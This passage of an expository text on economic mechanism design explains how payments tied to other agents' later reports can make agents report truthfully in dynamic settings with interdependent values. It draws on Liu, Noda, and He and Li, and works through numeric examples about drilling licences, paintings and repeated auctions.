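The penalty makes bribery harder, but the squared version does not prevent it. Suppose d is 1, so the expert's true value is −2 and the owner should pay 2. Without a penalty, she could offer the expert one cent to report −1, which would save her 1. With the squared penalty, a report of −1.5 saves her 0.5 and costs him 0.25, so the two can still share a gain of 0.25.

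Nath and colleagues note that their proofs work for any penalty that is zero when the reports match and positive otherwise. A penalty of twice the absolute difference would cost the expert 1 for that report, which is more than the owner saves. But when an expert has detected a lie, a larger penalty also gives them a stronger reason to go along with it.

### Whether agents can observe and report values

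MATRIX requires types to determine values exactly. In the earlier mechanism without a penalty, Nath and colleagues allowed for accidents such as power cuts and broken machines. Suppose a task of difficulty 1 costs the expert either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If he reports what happened, the owner pays 2 on average, which is all that her incentives require.

With the penalty, an honest expert would pay 1 every time, because the designer expects a report of −2 and the true value is always one unit away from that. He would do better to report −2 whatever happened, so accidents give him a reason to repeat what the first reports implied, even when nobody has lied. If he reported honestly, the penalty would on average equal the variance of his costs, so an expert with a marginal contribution below 1 would prefer to stay out.

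Agents must also learn their values before the designer settles the payments. An expert may know by the end of the day how much work a scan took, but a hospital may not find out for months whether he read it correctly. Liu considers it a strong assumption in practice that agents observe their values and that payments can depend on their reports of them. Liu's main example is a government that repeatedly sells the right to drill for oil in neighbouring areas. A firm may need years to learn what a field is worth, so Liu instead bases payments on the types that firms report in later periods.

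## Payments that depend on later reports

If today's types help predict tomorrow's, the other agents' reports tomorrow are evidence about whether an agent told the truth today. Liu shows that payments based on this evidence can restore truthfulness when values are interdependent.

In Liu's opening example, a government sells drilling licences for two neighbouring areas, one after the other, to firms A and B. A licence for an area with s units of oil is worth 2s − 1 to A and 3s − 6 to B.

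| Oil in the area | Worth to A | Worth to B | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | B |

Only A knows how much oil the first area holds, and only B learns, before the second sale, how much the second area holds. The two amounts are equal with probability 3/4.

Payments based on the first sale alone cannot make A report honestly. A should win if it reports 4 and lose if it reports 6. For A to report honestly, winning must cost at least 11 more than losing when the amount is 6, but at most 7 more when the amount is 4. In the second sale, B will report honestly at any price between 6 and 12.

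The government can fix the first sale by paying A a bonus if it gives up the licence. The bonus is b_4 if B later reports 4 for the second area, and b_6 if B reports 6. Without discounting, A's expected bonus equals the licence's worth to B if

(3/4)b_4 + (1/4)b_6 = 6 and (1/4)b_4 + (3/4)b_6 = 12

One solution is b_4 = 3 and b_6 = 15. When the amount is 4, A prefers a licence worth 7 to an expected bonus of 6, and when it is 6, A prefers an expected bonus of 12 to a licence worth 11. B's report does not change what B pays for the first licence, so B reports honestly too. Liu's bonuses, 4.5 and 14.5, also work but leave A indifferent when the amount is 4.

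A must not know B's later report in advance. If A knew that B would report 6, it would give up the licence for the bonus of 15 in either case. So the mechanism is EPIC only within each period.

### Why correlation within a period is not enough

Crémer and McLean's payments are bets on the other agents' current types. Within-period EPIC must hold even if an agent already knows those types, so a mechanism cannot rely on such bets to satisfy it.

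Over several periods, the bets can fail even when agents do not know one another's types. In Liu's variant of the example, B also has a signal of 4 or 6 at the first sale, and A learns beforehand whether B's signal has a 3/4 chance of matching its own or a 3/4 chance of differing from it. If A reports "match" and then wins by reporting 4, it pays 5 when B reports 4 and 13 when B reports 6.

If a match really is likely, A expects to pay 7 when its own signal is 4 and 11 when it is 6, so it can't gain by lying. But if the signals are likely to differ, A can still say "match", report 4 when its signal is 6, and pay 7 on average for a licence worth 11. This works because the government calculates the odds from information that A supplies, whereas A can't influence the odds that link the two areas in this way.

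### The construction for finitely many types

In Liu's general model, the probabilities of tomorrow's types depend on today's outcome and on everyone's types today. For a fixed outcome a and fixed current types θ_-i of the other agents, each type of agent i has its own list of probabilities for the other agents' types tomorrow, θ′_-i. The lists are *linearly independent* if none is a weighted sum of the other lists, where weights may be negative.

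Linear independence guarantees a solution b_i to the equations

δE[b_i(θ′_-i; a, θ_-i) | a, θ] = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, θ) for every type θ_i

The designer pays agent i the bonus b_i in the next period. On average, the bonus equals the value of today's outcome to the other agents, as in the team mechanism. Agent i's report affects the bonus only by changing the outcome.

To check truthfulness, suppose she makes a report leading to outcome a and reports truthfully from tomorrow on. Let B be the bonus she receives today for yesterday's outcome.

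1. She cannot change B now, because it depends only on past events and the others' reports.
2. From tomorrow on, she can expect the total value W(θ′) plus the bonus for today's outcome. Her payoff is therefore

   B + v_i(a, θ) + δE[W(θ′) + b_i(θ′_-i; a, θ_-i) | a, θ]

3. Inserting the equation for the bonus turns this into

   B + Σ_j v_j(a, θ) + δE[W(θ′) | a, θ]

4. The terms after B are the total value of choosing a today and following the efficient policy afterwards. They add up to at most W(θ), and the truth gives her exactly B + W(θ).

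This holds for all current types and after every history, so the mechanism is within-period EPIC. Unlike the proof for the dynamic pivot mechanism, this proof requires neither private values nor independent type transitions.

A weaker condition, *convex independence*, is also enough. It requires that no type's list be an average of the other types' lists. *Full surplus extraction and within-period ex post implementation in dynamic environments* (Noda 2019) has an example with four types and three possible later reports.

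| Agent's type | Chance of report x | Chance of report y | Chance of report z |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| N | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Adding the lists for K and N gives the same result as adding those for L and M, so the four lists are not linearly independent. But no list is an average of the other three, so the designer can attach a bet to the agent's own report. For example, an agent who claims to be K could receive 2 if the later report is x and pay 3 otherwise. On average, a true K breaks even, while an L or M who claims to be K loses 1 and an N who does so loses 2. The designer can scale up both payments until these expected losses exceed any gain from the lie.

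Liu notes that both conditions hold for almost all transition probabilities if an agent has no more possible types than there are possible profiles of the other agents' types in the next period. They fail if part of a firm's type, such as its drilling cost, is unrelated to anything the others will learn. If that cost enters the firm's value separately from the oil, the designer can combine Liu's payments with those of a dynamic VCG mechanism.

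### Solving for the payments with two types

The construction also works for the painting in the last section, which was worth x + c to Ada and y + c to Ben. Suppose Ada's two numbers, x and the resale price c, are either (6, 2) or (2, 6).

Next week, the designer offers Ben another painting by the same artist for 5. It is worth 7 to him if he finds that demand for the artist is strong, and 3 if he finds that it is weak. Strong demand has a probability of 0.8 if c is 6 and 0.3 if c is 2. If Ben gets the first painting, the designer pays Ada b_S when Ben reports strong demand and b_W when he reports weak demand. Without discounting, the equations are

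0.8b_S + 0.2b_W = y + 6 and 0.3b_S + 0.7b_W = y + 2

so b_S = y + 7.6 and b_W = y − 0.4. For y = 4, the bonuses are 11.6 and 3.6.

| Ada's type | Her value if she wins | Her expected bonus if Ben wins |
|---|---|---|
| x = 6, c = 2 | 8 | 0.3 × 11.6 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 6 |
| x = 2, c = 6 | 8 | 0.8 × 11.6 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 10 |

For any y, Ada compares x + c with y + c, so she wants the efficient outcome. Ben pays x + c if he wins the first painting, which gives him an incentive to report y truthfully. With δ = 0.9, the designer would divide both bonuses by 0.9.

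Ben would lose 2 on the second painting by claiming strong demand when it is weak, so he reports honestly if he acts alone. But this lie would raise Ada's bonus by 8, leaving them a net gain of 6 to share.

### The last period and other kinds of types

The last period has no later report to check against, so Liu assumes that the last decision can be made EPIC on its own, as in B's purchase of the second licence. Bayesian truthfulness would not be enough, because agents could lie in the previous period to change the designer's beliefs. Alternatively, the designer can fix the last decision in advance. All earlier decisions can then be efficient, and the loss from the last one becomes negligible as the number of periods grows.

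With infinitely many types, the equations for the bonuses may have no exact solution. Under continuous versions of the independence conditions, Liu finds payments that make the gain from any single lie as small as the designer likes. Exact truthfulness is possible if an agent's type is also correlated in this way with the others' types in every later period. The designer can then correct the remaining error with a payment one period later, correct what remains after that with another payment, and so on.

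If types evolve independently, later reports by the others contain no evidence about an agent's type. For this case, Liu (2018), in the *Supplement to "Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations"*, assumes that types are single numbers and extends the single-crossing condition to many periods. The condition requires an ordering of outcomes in which a rise in an agent's type favours higher outcomes, both for her and for the agents as a group, counting present and future value. For example, it could fail if a signal raised Ada's value from drilling today but raised Ben's value from drilling next week by more. If the condition holds, she pays for her effect on the others at each type where the decision switches. With private values, this is the dynamic pivot payment.

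### What Noda and He and Li add

Noda asks when a designer can induce truthful reports under a given decision rule, whatever the agents' values are. Convex independence is sufficient for this but not necessary. Suppose reporting type L leads to outcome l, reporting type R leads to outcome r, and later reports can distinguish the types only after r. Type R can then claim to be L without risk of detection, but not the reverse. The designer can deter L from lying with a bet on the later reports, and deter R with a fixed subsidy for reporting R. Noda calls the general condition *weak detectability*.

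The subsidy leaves the agent some of the surplus. To guarantee full extraction, the designer needs what Noda calls *strong detectability*, a condition like convex independence, but only in the first period. Weak detectability is much more common. In the *Supplement to "Full surplus extraction and within-period ex post implementation"*, Noda (2019) drew random probabilities for ten types and three possible later signals, with a different outcome for each type. Weak detectability held in 96.07% of cases and strong detectability in 0.26%.

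Noda's full extraction leaves each agent with an expected payoff of zero at every profile of first-period types. An agent's payoff from staying may later become negative, so the designer takes a deposit at the start and refunds it with interest at the end. In Liu's version, each agent pays an entrance fee in each period and later receives a nonnegative bonus. She is then always willing to stay, provided no outcome has a negative value for her.

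*Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) assumes independent types and does not use correlation. Agents report the values they realised in the previous period, as in Mezzetti's mechanism. The paper's contribution is to balance the budget in every period when everyone is honest. Liu's basic payments run large deficits, although another version gives each agent an equal share of the total value and balances the budget on average in each period.

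| | Evidence used | Truthfulness | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Others' later types, under linear or convex independence | Within-period EPIC | In every period, with entrance fees |
| Noda | Later types, under weak or strong detectability | Within-period EPIC | At the start, and later with a deposit |
| He and Li | Reported values, with independent types | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | No condition imposed |

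### When the correlation is weak

Suppose that the two areas in the licence example hold the same amount of oil with probability q instead of 3/4. The bonuses become

b_4 = 9 − 3/(2q − 1) and b_6 = 9 + 3/(2q − 1)

The last column of the table shows how far the true probability can fall before A starts to lie, if the government keeps the bonuses it calculated for q.

| q | b_4 | b_6 | Lowest true probability at which A is honest |
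|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 15 | 0.667 |
| 0.55 | −21 | 39 | 0.533 |
| 0.51 | −141 | 159 | 0.507 |

At q = 0.51, A gives up a licence worth 11 by reporting honestly, and then has a 49% chance of having to pay 141. If A could refuse to pay, it would always claim that the amount was 6, because even when the amount was 4, the chance of receiving 159 would be worth about 78. The government could instead collect 141 in advance and later pay A either nothing or 300. But A would then need 141 in cash to compete for a licence worth at most 11 to it, and a firm that disliked risk might still refuse.

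The government also has less room for error. If it sets the bonuses for a probability of 0.51 but the true probability is 0.505, A expects a bonus of 7.5 when the amount is 4 and 10.5 when it is 6, so A lies in both cases. At q = 0.75, the government can be wrong by eight percentage points without causing A to lie. With Liu's bonuses of 4.5 and 14.5, however, A would lie when the amount was 4 if the true probability were even slightly below 3/4.

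Liu proves that no payment has to be larger than

(1/δ)(1 + 4/d) × max |Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, θ)|

where d is the smallest distance between one type's list of probabilities and any average of the other types' lists. In the original licence example, d is about 0.71 and the limit is about 80, well above the actual maximum of 15. The limit is useful only if d stays away from zero. Noda's supplement gives an example in which correlation fades so quickly that the required payments grow without limit even after discounting. For mechanisms with no end date, both Liu and Noda therefore assume that the correlation never falls below some fixed level.

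### A simpler auction and the remaining objections

Sometimes the designer can manage with less information. Suppose that an object is for sale in every period and is worth s_i + 2s_j to bidder i. The bidder with the lower signal should win, which no auction can achieve on its own. In Liu's repeated auction, the lowest bid wins, and each bidder bids three times her signal. The winner pays her rival's bid, 3s_j, and in the next period pays a further

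(4/δ)(s_j′ − s_j)

where s_j′ is the rival's next signal, which the auctioneer infers from his next bid. If s_j′ is on average equal to the mean of today's two signals, the winner expects to gain

s_i + 2s_j − 3s_j − 2(s_i − s_j) = s_j − s_i

This is positive exactly when her signal is lower. With signals of 4 and 6, she gets an object worth 16, pays 18 and expects to receive 4 later. The auctioneer needs to know how to predict only one average, not the whole distribution.

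With no end date, Liu's general construction can make any decision rule truthful, whether or not the rule is efficient, but Liu calls such results "somewhat unrealistic". They assume that everyone knows the transition probabilities, that no other designer competes for the agents, and that agents are risk-neutral, have unlimited liability and neither collude nor default. Liu suggests that the results may show the limits of mechanism design theory rather than offer a practical proposal. Noda cites an older criticism of Crémer and McLean's result, that a theory in which designers can nearly always take the whole surplus may be a poor model of real institutions. Noda suggests that this criticism may be even more serious when there are many periods.
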